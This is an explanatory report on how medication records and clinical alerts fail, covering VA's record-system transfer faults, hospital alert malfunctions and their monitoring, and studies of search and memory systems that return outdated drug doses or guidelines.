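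Reconciliation can also create such gaps. At VA's Columbus, Ohio, site, nurses using the new system clicked a button marked "complete" to show that they had finished reviewing a patient's medications. Clicking it made the medication order inactive, and the system did not notify the prescribing doctor. By the time VA noticed, in January 2023, nurses had unintentionally canceled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients. To anyone who opened one of those charts, it would have looked like someone had decided to stop the drug. VA retrained the nurses and asked for the button to be disabled, but the button was still active in August.

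### What the tests left out

Oracle had tested the connection before VA used it, following a plan that VA's modernization office drew up. The tests focused on whether data from the new system reached the repository. Nobody checked whether the data were accurate when a clinician at a VistA site used them.

When a member of Congress asked why testing had missed the problem, Sicilia said he wasn't sure. He said much of the testing was manual and that Oracle, VA and the pharmacy councils all took part. David Case, the deputy inspector general, called for end-to-end testing, which covers the whole process. Here, a tester could enter an invented patient's prescriptions in the new system, send them through the mail-order service, and then open VistA as a doctor would. The tester would check that the medication list was complete, order a drug that should trigger a warning, and see whether the warning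 appeared.

The choice of test patients matters as much as the length of the path. A test using a patient with one prescription would have passed, because the numbers went wrong only when the mail-order service processed two or more prescriptions together. To catch the other problems, a tester would have had to stop a drug in the new system and then look for it in VistA.

Later testing caught some faults of this sort in time. In February 2024, VA and Oracle held back a feature meant to show doctors any changes pharmacists made to their prescriptions. Evans said it worked in well over 95% of test cases but failed for some unusual insulin schedules and inhaler strengths. A test that used only ordinary tablets would have missed these failures. VA had switched on an earlier version in April 2023 but had to withdraw it because dosage instructions were getting lost.

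VA's inspectors also reviewed testing for a Chicago-area site that switched record systems in March 2024. According to Nextgov's *Change Healthcare attack delayed EHR testing at Chicago site, VA watchdog says* (2025), they examined a sample of connections and found that VA and Oracle had run the right tests but documented the results poorly. The inspectors attributed the poor documentation partly to a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a payment company.

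### Manual checks in place of automatic ones

VA told leaders at VistA sites that, until the bad data were gone, doctors should check new prescriptions by hand for any patient who had received care at a new site. Evans said doctors could do this by typing everything the patient takes into a commercial online drug-interaction checker that VA pays for. He found its information more useful than the automatic warnings and said that many doctors would use it anyway.

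The tool can only check the drugs that someone types in, so the doctor first needs an accurate medication list. One VA leader told the inspectors that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 drugs or more, and that doctors and pharmacists would have to work through these lists without effective help from the record system. The inspectors considered the manual checks complex, slow and too dependent on constant vigilance. They doubted that staff could keep up these checks and worried about burnout and further medication errors.

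They also found that VA had no way to confirm that frontline staff had received the instructions or were following them. Evans said at the hearing that the manual check was not required. VA offered sites a reminder that appeared when a doctor ordered a drug for an affected patient, but sites could choose whether to install it, and only some did.

In its formal response, VA reported that every site had acknowledged receiving the June 2023 safety notice. Like the original tests, these acknowledgments show only that a message arrived, not what the doctor did next. The inspectors kept their recommendation open until VA could document more.

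Patients could also have caught errors, but VA was slow to notify them. In June 2023, a review team recommended writing to everyone who had received a prescription through a new site. The draft letter asked veterans to bring their medications to appointments in the original containers, but the inspectors objected that it left out the risk of harm. In August, the team emailed the plan to regional and local leaders. It was still marked as a draft, with no date for sending the letters and no one responsible for sending them. VA had sent no letters by the time of the hearing, where Evans promised that it would notify the patients.

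### Closed recommendations and a growing rollout

The inspectors made nine recommendations, and VA OIG has closed all of them as implemented. It closed the one on notifying patients on November 7, 2024, and the one on correcting the repository on February 6, 2025. That month, VA had planned to introduce a redesigned connection that would also send the missing status changes. VA OIG closed the recommendations on reviewing patients for harm and on making VistA doctors aware of the manual checks on May 19, 2025, and the last two on August 26. The published list of closures doesn't include a count of patients harmed.

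The new system still has other problems. The Spokesman-Review reported that in September 2025 VA told doctors and pharmacists to stop using a tool that verifies doses because users could not tell which of its content was correct. This response was stricter than the one in 2023, when VA left the repository's checks running and asked staff to compensate for the faults in them.

As of January 2026, VA had not fully carried out 32 of the inspectors' recommendations about the new system, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). In August, Congressman Baumgartner (2026) wrote to VA's secretary about seven open recommendations from three audits. None came from the pharmacy report, but one concerned importing records from outside providers, another step where prescriptions can go missing.

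In September, Harris (2026) told Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that VA had not fully implemented 14 of 18 recommendations from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. These included ones on how VA handles users' problem reports and on independent testing of the system in use. In November, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* that a former Oracle employee claimed to have been laid off for warning supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems.

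VA resumed the rollout in 2026, beginning in Michigan. Four medical centers in Ohio and Kentucky switched in June (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*), and three in Indiana followed in August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). VA plans to reach about 170 sites by 2031. Until then, prescriptions will have to pass between the two systems. A veteran who visits two sites is most likely to need that transfer when about half of the sites have switched.

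## Changed drug codes and empty replies in a Boston hospital's alerts

VA's alerts failed because prescriptions reached VistA with wrong identifiers or didn't reach it at all. An alert can also fail when the patient's prescription records are complete and correct, because its rule depends on other stored information, such as a list of drug codes. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One began when a drug's code changed, and another when an outside service sent back empty replies.

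### A new code for amiodarone

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes makes it overactive. The hospital wanted every patient on the drug to have a thyroid test once a year. Its outpatient record system, built in-house, showed doctors a reminder if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid test from the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by the system's internal code, 40.

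In November 2009, staff changed that code to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The rule was now an outdated record, although every patient's prescription was still correct.

Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued, and a test of the rule on one of them the day after the change would have passed. Patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099, which the rule did not recognize. But they weren't due for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so for the first 12 months the broken rule produced the same reminders as a working one. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and others started it under the new one.

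Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system for a study that compared record systems from different vendors. He picked the thyroid reminder as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. The hospital fixed the rule the next day so that it recognized both codes, more than three years after the fault began.

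No log lists the reminders that failed to appear, so Wright and colleagues had to estimate them. They took the daily counts from before and after the fault and fitted a linear model, which has this form:

expected reminders on day *d* = *a* + *b* × *d* + *c* × *w*

Here *w* is 1 on weekends and 0 on weekdays. The *b* term allows for gradual growth in the number of reminders, and the *c* term for the drop on weekends, when fewer patients come in. The model predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system showed only 23,519. The difference is 9,774 missed reminders, or 29% of the expected total.

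That estimate assumes the number of reminders would otherwise have grown in a straight line. It also counts reminders, not patients, and one patient can set off the same reminder many times. Some doctors would have ordered the test without a reminder, so the figure doesn't show how many patients went untested.

A changed code can also cause too many alerts. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital laboratory that began reporting thyroid results under the code "TSH3" instead of "TSH." The hospital's reminder did not detect the new results, so it prompted doctors to test patients who had just been tested. An agent that finds drugs and results by code could likewise overlook a drug the patient takes or order a test the patient doesn't need.

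### A service that no longer recognized aspirin

Another reminder at the Brigham suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to prevent clots in patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one and had no medical reason to avoid it. The rule used a separate service that sorted drugs into classes, rather than listing every antiplatelet drug by code. This was a reasonable way to avoid the amiodarone problem, since staff could add a new drug to the class without changing the rule, but it meant the reminder worked only when the service was working.

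In 2012, the server that ran the service restarted, and a database fault made the service report that no drugs were antiplatelets. Aspirin was still on patients' medication lists, but the rule no longer counted it, so the system recommended antiplatelet drugs for patients who were already taking them. Over 19 days the reminder appeared 94,343 times, nearly four times the 24,751 that the linear model predicted. Doctors began complaining almost immediately, but the teams involved needed several weeks to find the cause and fix it.

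An error message would have been safer than an empty reply, because programmers can write software to try again after an error, warn the user or hold back the advice. The empty reply was in the correct format and looked like an ordinary answer, since most drugs aren't antiplatelets. The rule made the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false, so it took the empty reply to mean that the drug was not an antiplatelet.

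The effect of an empty reply depends on the rule that uses it. The Brigham's reminder appeared when the patient had no antiplatelet drug, so the empty reply caused thousands of false alerts, and people noticed them. A rule that warns of bleeding when the patient *does* take a blood thinner would have shown no warning. Suppose Mrs. Lind, who takes apixaban, asks for prescription-strength ibuprofen, and the clinic's agent queries a similar service to find out which of her drugs are blood thinners. If the service returns an empty list, the agent approves the ibuprofen. A language model can very likely identify apixaban as a blood thinner from its training, so it could catch the contradiction, but only if it also reads her medication list. A simple precaution is to test the service with a question whose answer is known, such as whether aspirin is an antiplatelet drug, before trusting a negative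 reply. Researchers who test AI agents now inject faulty tool replies to see whether the agents detect them.

One hospital in the collection by Wright and colleagues sent its imaging orders to an outside service, which returned advice on whether each scan was appropriate. For four days the replies did not reach the record system, so the alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, and nobody complained. *The Value of Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Yoshida, Fei and colleagues, 2018) reports a very similar outage, possibly the same one, at Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent organization. Doctors there saw no error message, and the researchers suspected that some might have been glad to stop getting the alerts. In both accounts, automatic monitoring of alert counts exposed the failure.

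### How common these malfunctions are

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's information technology. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Changes to codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites, and upgrades of the record software had contributed also at 18. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the officers, while only six officers had found any by reviewing alert performance reports. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached a user, and 18 had little or no confidence.

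The survey is good evidence that the Brigham was not unusual, but it doesn't reliably measure how common malfunctions are. The researchers called their sample nonrepresentative. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, which would make 27 out of 29 too high. But they could report only malfunctions that somebody had noticed, which could make the figure too low.

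The later collection, which gives more detail about causes, contains 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, gathered through interviews, surveys and analysis of alert data. Wright and colleagues classified each malfunction by its cause, how it was discovered, when it began and how it affected the alert. Mistakes in designing or building the rule caused 25. Another 20 came from changes in things the rule relied on: new codes or terms (10), new values for existing codes (6) and trouble with outside services (4). In one example of a new value, a system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds, and rules that used weight in their calculations malfunctioned. In 31 of the 68 cases, the rule had worked properly at first.

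Alerts appeared when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. Missing alerts are probably undercounted, because users reported more than half of the malfunctions and are much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one.

### Watching how often each alert appears

After the amiodarone discovery, the Brigham team graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had dropped off abruptly in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children of other ages continued as usual. The change log contained no explanation, so the team had old backup tapes restored. They found that someone had added conditions for the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so both were always false and no child qualified. Using the linear model,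 the team estimated that 176,708 alerts were lost over 850 days.

Users immediately reported the remaining Brigham malfunction, so nobody needed a graph to spot it. A software upgrade had set off many false reminders, including recommendations for mammograms and Pap smears in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried the same approach at Oregon Health & Science University, which used software from Epic, a large commercial vendor. They examined five years of counts for 226 alerts, which were active for a combined 8,300 months. Kassakian reviewed every graph and marked 21 alerts as suspicious. On investigation, four had malfunctioned, eight had changed for legitimate reasons, and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had previously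 noticed any of the four malfunctions.

One of those faults came from a formulary list. The hospital wanted doctors to order enoxaparin, a blood thinner, through a set of linked orders that recorded who was managing the treatment, so staff had put a dummy entry for the drug in the list. Choosing it triggered an alert that directed the doctor to the linked orders. During routine maintenance in 2015, staff created a new list that contained the real drug entry instead. Doctors who searched for enoxaparin now found the real entry, which the alert's rule did not include. The alert had appeared roughly 60 to 100 times a month, and it now appeared fewer than ten times, only because some doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favorites. Leftover copies of an old entry had also kept the amiodarone alert partly working. The new enoxaparin entry was correct, so an agent that ordered from it would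 have gotten the right drug, but without the safety check.

Four faults in 8,300 alert-months works out to a little more than one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained changes were also faults, the rate would be nearly four a year.

### What 95% and 29% mean for staff

Looking at hundreds of graphs takes time, so the Oregon team also tested control charts, a method from factory quality control. A control chart compares each week's or month's count with the long-run average. The researchers used four warning signs: one count more than three standard deviations from the average, two out of three consecutive counts more than two standard deviations away on the same side, eight counts in a row on the same side, or six in a row rising or falling. For counts like these, the standard deviation is usually about the square root of the average. An alert that averages 100 appearances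 a month would trigger the first warning sign if its monthly count fell below 70 or rose above 130.

The charts could be used on 154 of the 226 alerts. The others lacked a stable period long enough to compare against. Kassakian and colleagues lacked the resources to investigate all 154, so they counted an alert as a real problem if Kassakian had marked its graph as suspicious. He had marked 19 of the 154. The charts flagged 62, including 18 of those 19. The team therefore reports a sensitivity (the share of real problems that a test finds) of 95%, or 18 out of 19, and a positive predictive value (the share of its warnings that are real) of 29%, or 18 out of 62.

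The 95% and 29% figures therefore measure how well the charts agreed with an expert's visual judgment, not the share of malfunctions they caught or the share of warnings that led to one. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts, about 5%, had a confirmed fault. Seven more had changed for legitimate reasons, eight were never explained, and the team did not investigate the other 44. The charts also couldn't handle the fourth confirmed fault, a seasonal flu vaccine alert that nobody had switched back on because the analyst responsible was on leave.

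The 62 warnings over five years average about one a month, which seems manageable for staff, although a live system might flag the same alert repeatedly. Investigating each warning can take a lot of work. The researchers searched edit histories and work logs and talked with analysts, pharmacists and clinical users, but still couldn't explain nine of the 21 suspicious alerts. Some of the changes were years old by then, and the system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it. The team expected investigations to be much easier if they started soon after a change.

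### Later monitoring

Partners HealthCare has run this kind of monitoring on a larger scale. By June 2017, a program checked about 570 alerts every week for changes in their usual pattern. Yoshida and colleagues tested it on 380 graphs and report a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 30%. Those figures are consistent with the program finding six of only eight real changes and raising 14 false alarms. If so, the 75% is based on just eight cases.

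In 11 months of use, the program flagged 128 changes, and staff reviewed 97 of them. Five led to a repair, or about one in 20, similar to the Oregon share. Another 63 were real changes that needed no action, 24 were false alarms and five were still under investigation. One false alarm came on July 4, when doctors ordered fewer scans because of the holiday.

Partners also ran each new or revised alert for at least two weeks in a silent mode that doctors couldn't see. The alerts had already passed formal testing, but 92 of 248 (37%) had a malfunction or significant room for improvement. A clinic could test an agent the same way, by having it draft orders that nobody receives and checking them against the charts. Not every hospital can afford such a program. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarizes 47 practices that experts recommended and notes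 that the most robust ones require a data warehouse, a central store of the hospital's data.

Sudden changes are the easiest to catch. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, developed a method that removes the weekly pattern from an alert's daily counts and then looks at the latest 14 days. It compares how well the counts fit a single average with how well they fit two averages, one before and one after some day *c*. The score is the largest difference in log likelihood over all the days it tries:

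score = max over *c* of (log *L*<sub>*c*</sub> − log *L*<sub>0</sub>)

*L*<sub>*c*</sub> is the likelihood of the counts if the average changed on day *c*, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is their likelihood if it stayed the same. The new method found changes sooner than older methods did when the researchers doubled or halved an alert's counts. When they raised or lowered the counts by only a fifth or a sixth, every method did much worse, and the new one had no statistically significant advantage. The amiodarone reminders declined over more than two years, so any two-week window would have shown almost no change.

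Even a clear change in alert counts doesn't show what caused it. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. The count for one alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of the hospital's universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

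Counts also miss alerts that appear at the right times but give the wrong advice, as happened in 14 of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection. In *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025), researchers at Mass General Brigham found eight malfunctions in a single alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and patients' charts. Rubins, Wright and colleagues point out in *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring* that monitoring programs also generally don't track how long an alert takes to appear, which matters more as alerts come to rely on outside services.

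For changed codes, watching the information that goes into a rule may work better. One medical center had a reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand, Equetro, became available, nobody added it to the rule. An analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for an older brand that the rule included, and found that doctors had switched to Equetro. A similar check at the Brigham would have shown new amiodarone prescriptions under code 40 stopping in November 2009, a year before the first reminder went missing.

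## Search that returns superseded facts

The thyroid reminder in Boston failed because it searched for an exact code that had changed. Many AI agents search by meaning instead, so a search for "blood thinner" can find an order for apixaban. This avoids some problems with codes, but after a dose changes, the agent's store of facts often contains both the old and new statements, and a search by meaning has no good way to rank the current one first.

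### Why old and new versions tie

Similarity search software turns each stored text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. It does the same with the question, then ranks the stored texts by how close their vectors are in direction to the question's.

Suppose Mrs. Lind's clinic stored "Mrs. Lind takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day" in January and the same sentence with "2.5 mg" in March. When the agent searches for her current apixaban dose, its query names the patient and the drug but not the dose, so both records match about equally well.

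Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, uses a simple model of this problem. Leaving out scaling and random variation, each version of a fact has the vector

*x* = *k* + *g* × *v*

where *k* represents the subject (Mrs. Lind's apixaban), *v* represents the value (the dose), and *g* sets how much the value shifts the vector. The question's vector is just *k*. How well a version matches therefore depends on how its *v* happens to line up with *k*, which has nothing to do with which dose is newer. Adding "current" to the question doesn't help much, because neither statement says whether it is current.

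Murshed measured the problem on 892 real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact, such as which team an athlete played for or who chaired an organization, had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Murshed turned each value into a short sentence, stored the sentences in date order, and asked for the current value of each fact. Wikidata's dates determined the right answers. Murshed tuned the search methods on 424 of the facts and tested them on the other 468.

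Similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the test questions and the current one first for 46.4%. It almost always found the right subject but was no better than chance at ranking the current version first. Keyword search was slightly worse, with an outdated statement first for 59.2%. These rates apply only to facts that have changed, so an agent that also looks up fixed facts, such as birth dates and blood types, would have a lower overall error rate.

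### Sorting the results by date

A simple fix is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with a current answer in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. Another method gives every statement a bonus for being recent:

score = similarity + λ × *d*<sup>age</sup>

Here *d* is less than 1, so the bonus shrinks as a statement ages, and λ sets how much the bonus counts. This method reached 78.4%.

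Re-sorting two results works well only when a fact has two versions. It put the current version first for 96.7% of test facts with exactly two versions, but for only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more. Mrs. Lind's apixaban dose has changed once, so it would be an easy case. For a patient on warfarin, an older blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust often, the record could hold a dozen versions of the dose. Sorting more results would cover more versions, but if the agent sorts too many, a newer statement about something else can end up first.

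### When a model reads both versions

Sorting reorders the results but doesn't remove any. An agent usually passes several results to its language model. For 97.4% of Murshed's questions, the top five results after re-sorting still included both a current and an outdated version.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an outdated passage harms a model's answers. The researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, beginning with June and July 2024, and used a text-comparison program to find changed sentences. A small language model then screened out edits that didn't alter a fact. For each remaining change, a larger model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer, and the new and old sentences served as evidence. The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions. They told the models the current date and when each document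 was last modified, and instructed them to prioritize the most current information.

The table shows how the models answered when they received one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, and how they answered when they also received an outdated passage. In the remaining cases, the model gave no definite answer.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
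|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The extra reading doesn't explain the decline, because when Ouyang and colleagues increased the irrelevant passages from two to six, the largest model's share of correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The models did worst when the search found only the outdated passage, because they often gave a confident wrong answer. When it found neither version, they were more likely to reply that they didn't know.

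Ouyang and colleagues also tried a search engine that ranked older documents lower. The share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

Murshed found that a better search ranking can make answers worse. Murshed gave two models the top five statements without their dates. Re-sorting by date raised GLM-4.6's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.7% but lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's from 55.8% to 32.9%.

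The cause was the order of the statements. Given only the current statement, Qwen answered 99.1% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 85.0% when an outdated statement came before the current one, and to 31.4% when the outdated statement came after it. Qwen mostly answered from the last statement it was given, and re-sorting had put the current statement first. When Murshed reversed the re-sorted list, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%.

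The smaller Qwen model in the Wikipedia test also did better with the newest passage last, but Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest passage first. A clinic would have to test which order works better with its model, and again whenever it changes models.

To isolate the effect of old versions, Murshed compared keeping every version of a stored fact with keeping only the latest. Both methods returned the same first search result for each of the 468 questions, but Qwen's accuracy was 32.7% when every version was kept and 98.3% when only the latest was. GLM-4.6's accuracy was 68.4% and 97.9%, respectively. Someone who checked only the first search result would have rated the methods equal, and checking whether the current version was anywhere in the top five would have slightly favored keeping every version.

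Showing the year beside each statement nearly eliminated the gap. Qwen then scored 98.3% with both methods, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% and 97.2%. This remedy is easy to apply, but its success seems to contradict two other results. Ouyang and colleagues also supplied dates, but their models still did much worse with an outdated passage. When Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, their models' answers barely changed.

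Differences between the tests may explain this. The models in the date test by Ahmed and colleagues saw only the old document, so they had no newer one to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues supplied both versions, but their dates showed when each document was last edited, whereas Murshed's showed when each fact took effect. If that explanation is right, an agent that finds both of Mrs. Lind's orders with their start dates will probably choose 2.5 mg, but one that finds only the January order will have little to indicate that it is outdated.

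### Overwriting an old entry or marking it invalid

When a new version of a fact arrives, a system can also overwrite the old entry, or keep it and mark it invalid so that searches rank it lower or leave it out. In Murshed's test, both methods put a current statement first for 97.2% of the questions when the system was good at recognizing which statements concerned the same fact. Marking entries invalid meant storing 995 statements, compared with 467 for overwriting. With a less reliable recognition method, overwriting did slightly better, at 85.9% compared with 82.1%.

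For medical records, marking entries invalid is still better than overwriting them. If a system mistakes two drugs for one, overwriting destroys a correct entry, but an entry only marked invalid can be restored. Old doses also remain useful, since a doctor investigating a bleed that Mrs. Lind had in February would need to know that she was taking 5 mg then. Murshed likewise advises against overwriting when the history is part of the record.

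#### Recognizing the same fact

Both methods depend on recognizing that two statements concern the same fact. When every statement used the subject's full name, exact name matching put a current statement first for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Merging statements with similar vectors, a common approach in agent memory, put a current statement first for 85.9% of questions with full names and 51.3% with short forms. With short forms, a table of alternative names achieved 77.6%, and using the same table to interpret the question as well raised this to 91.2%.

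Murshed also asked GLM-4.6 to decide whether statements were about the same fact. It reached only 84.6% with full names and 45.9% with short forms, mostly because it failed to link statements that belonged together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GLM-4.6, which had no list of names.

Drugs also go by several names. One note may say "apixaban," another "Eliquis," its brand name, and a third "her blood thinner." RxNorm, the standard drug vocabulary, already links the first two. The third is harder to link because somebody has to know which blood thinner the writer meant.

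Keeping one entry per drug can also lose information when two entries are valid at once. The VA patient who needed prednisone, for example, had separate morning and evening doses, and a system that stored these as separate facts and kept only the latest would lose one of them. In Murshed's larger test, many facts had several valid values. Even with perfect recognition, keeping one entry per fact returned 89.0% of the valid values in the top five, compared with 94.0% for a system that kept everything and favored recent statements.

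#### Late letters and wrong dates

Simple overwriting keeps whichever statement arrived last, while re-sorting relies on the dates. Murshed scrambled the dates and the order of arrival separately. Scrambling the dates lowered re-sorting's score from 92.5% to 48.4%, about the same as plain similarity search, but didn't affect overwriting. Scrambling the order of arrival lowered overwriting's score from 97.2% to 47.2% but didn't affect re-sorting.

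Medical letters often arrive out of order because some take weeks, like the discharge reports in Nybakke's study. Suppose a hospital letter from February, listing Mrs. Lind's dose as 5 mg, reaches her clinic on March 20. A system that overwrites would replace the correct 2.5 mg, and the agent would see only the wrong dose, with no sign of a conflict. When Murshed made an outdated statement arrive late for a quarter of the facts, the score for overwriting fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but failed when the dates were wrong.

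#### What memory software does in practice

Murshed tested three ready-made memory systems for agents on 150 of the facts. One, Graphiti, marks old facts invalid. It did so for 157 of 179 changes, but its default search didn't use the marks, so a current fact came first for only 34.7% of the questions, compared with 46.0% for plain similarity search. When Murshed moved the valid facts to the top, Graphiti's figure rose to 83.3%, and Qwen's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

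Earlier versions of Mem0, another of the systems, used a language model to decide whether each new fact should update an old one. In release 2.0.11, normal storage only added new facts, although the documented commands had not changed. A clinic that upgraded could lose this updating feature without seeing an error, much as software upgrades disrupted alerts at many of the hospitals that Wright and colleagues surveyed.

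Murshed also rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a language model reviews related entries whenever a new fact arrives and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, Qwen answered 98.0% of the questions correctly, the best result among the four systems. When Qwen made them, the system deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts. On a medication list, such an error could remove a drug the patient still takes.

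### Superseded clinical guidelines

Murshed's test covers facts whose old value is replaced by a new one, but a guideline can also drop a recommendation without replacing it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that the European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline suggested considering for some patients. The 2025 guideline removed the advice after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder.

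Removed advice is especially hard for a search engine to handle. If the new guideline no longer discusses the drug, the best match is the old passage, and re-sorting by date can't help because there is no newer passage. The VA's repository had a similar gap, because it received no message when a doctor stopped a drug. An agent could avoid relying on the old passage by checking whether the guideline it came from is the latest edition.

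Since 2025, researchers have tested models in several ways on guidelines that have changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, came closest to testing an agent that does its own searching. They matched old and new editions of guidelines from the same organizations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible answers and "I don't know."

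Search tools made little difference. GPT-5 answered 79.7% of the questions correctly without them, 85.3% with a toolkit called ToolUniverse and 76.6% with an agent called Biomni. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% without tools and stayed within about a point of that with either one. In one failure, the agent found the right guideline, but a separate web search added other documents and the final answer was wrong. Guan and colleagues blame the conflict between sources. That fits the results with Wikipedia passages, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

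Supplying an outdated document directly shows its effect more clearly. Ahmed and colleagues collected 87 reversals of medical advice. In one test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had gotten right without it, so even a strong model's own knowledge gave it little protection. The models could generally use what they read, since they followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. The researchers also tried re-ranking documents by relevance, date and signs that a newer one had replaced them. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10.0 points.

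Giving a model the current guideline doesn't always make it reject the old advice. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired 195 current recommendations on diabetes and infectious diseases with versions they wrote to look outdated. They tested seven models on 4,290 invented patient scenarios. Without retrieval, GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Retrieving current guidance made all the models more likely to endorse it, but two small models became worse at rejecting the outdated versions. Because Wu and colleagues invented the old advice, their results are weaker evidence about real guideline changes than those of Guan and colleagues.

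Models do better when they receive the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way on 1,709 real revisions. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes. Of its answers, 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% fully reflected the new recommendation.

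Most of the incomplete answers did not repeat old advice. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng and colleagues studied more closely, fully applied only 58.5% of the revisions but kept outdated content in just 5.9% of its answers. It more often left out a condition, such as which patients should get a treatment, or misstated how strong a recommendation was. Two clinicians reviewed a sample that included 144 incomplete answers and judged 61 of them clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence cut outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers but did not significantly increase the share of revisions it fully applied.

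No published test appears to have done the same with superseded drug labels, the official documents that give a drug's doses and warnings. *FDARxBench* (2026) contains 17,223 questions about 700 US labels, including some that a model should decline to answer because the label lacks the evidence. Its stated aims don't include comparing old labels with revised ones. A model could therefore do well on it and still give a dose from a label the manufacturer has since revised.

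A search system can handle removed advice by indexing both the editions and the changes between them. A search for sacituzumab govitecan could then find the 2025 deletion along with the 2024 advice. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that indexes changes this way for technical and legal documents, and recommends showing the source and version of every passage it retrieves. The system's evaluation did not include clinical guidelines.

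## Patient records corrected after an agent has read them

Better search helps only if the agent searches again. An agent that handles the same patient repeatedly often saves facts and summaries from the chart so that it doesn't have to read the whole chart each time. These derived notes can remain unchanged after the source records are corrected.

Suppose a pharmacy files another patient's warfarin prescription under Mrs. Lind's name. Her clinic's agent reads the record, saves a note that she takes warfarin, and adds to its summary that she is on two blood thinners. The next day the pharmacy marks the record "withdrawn" because it was misfiled, but the agent's note and summary stay the same. A week later a hospital asks for her medication list, and the agent writes it from its notes, which still include warfarin.

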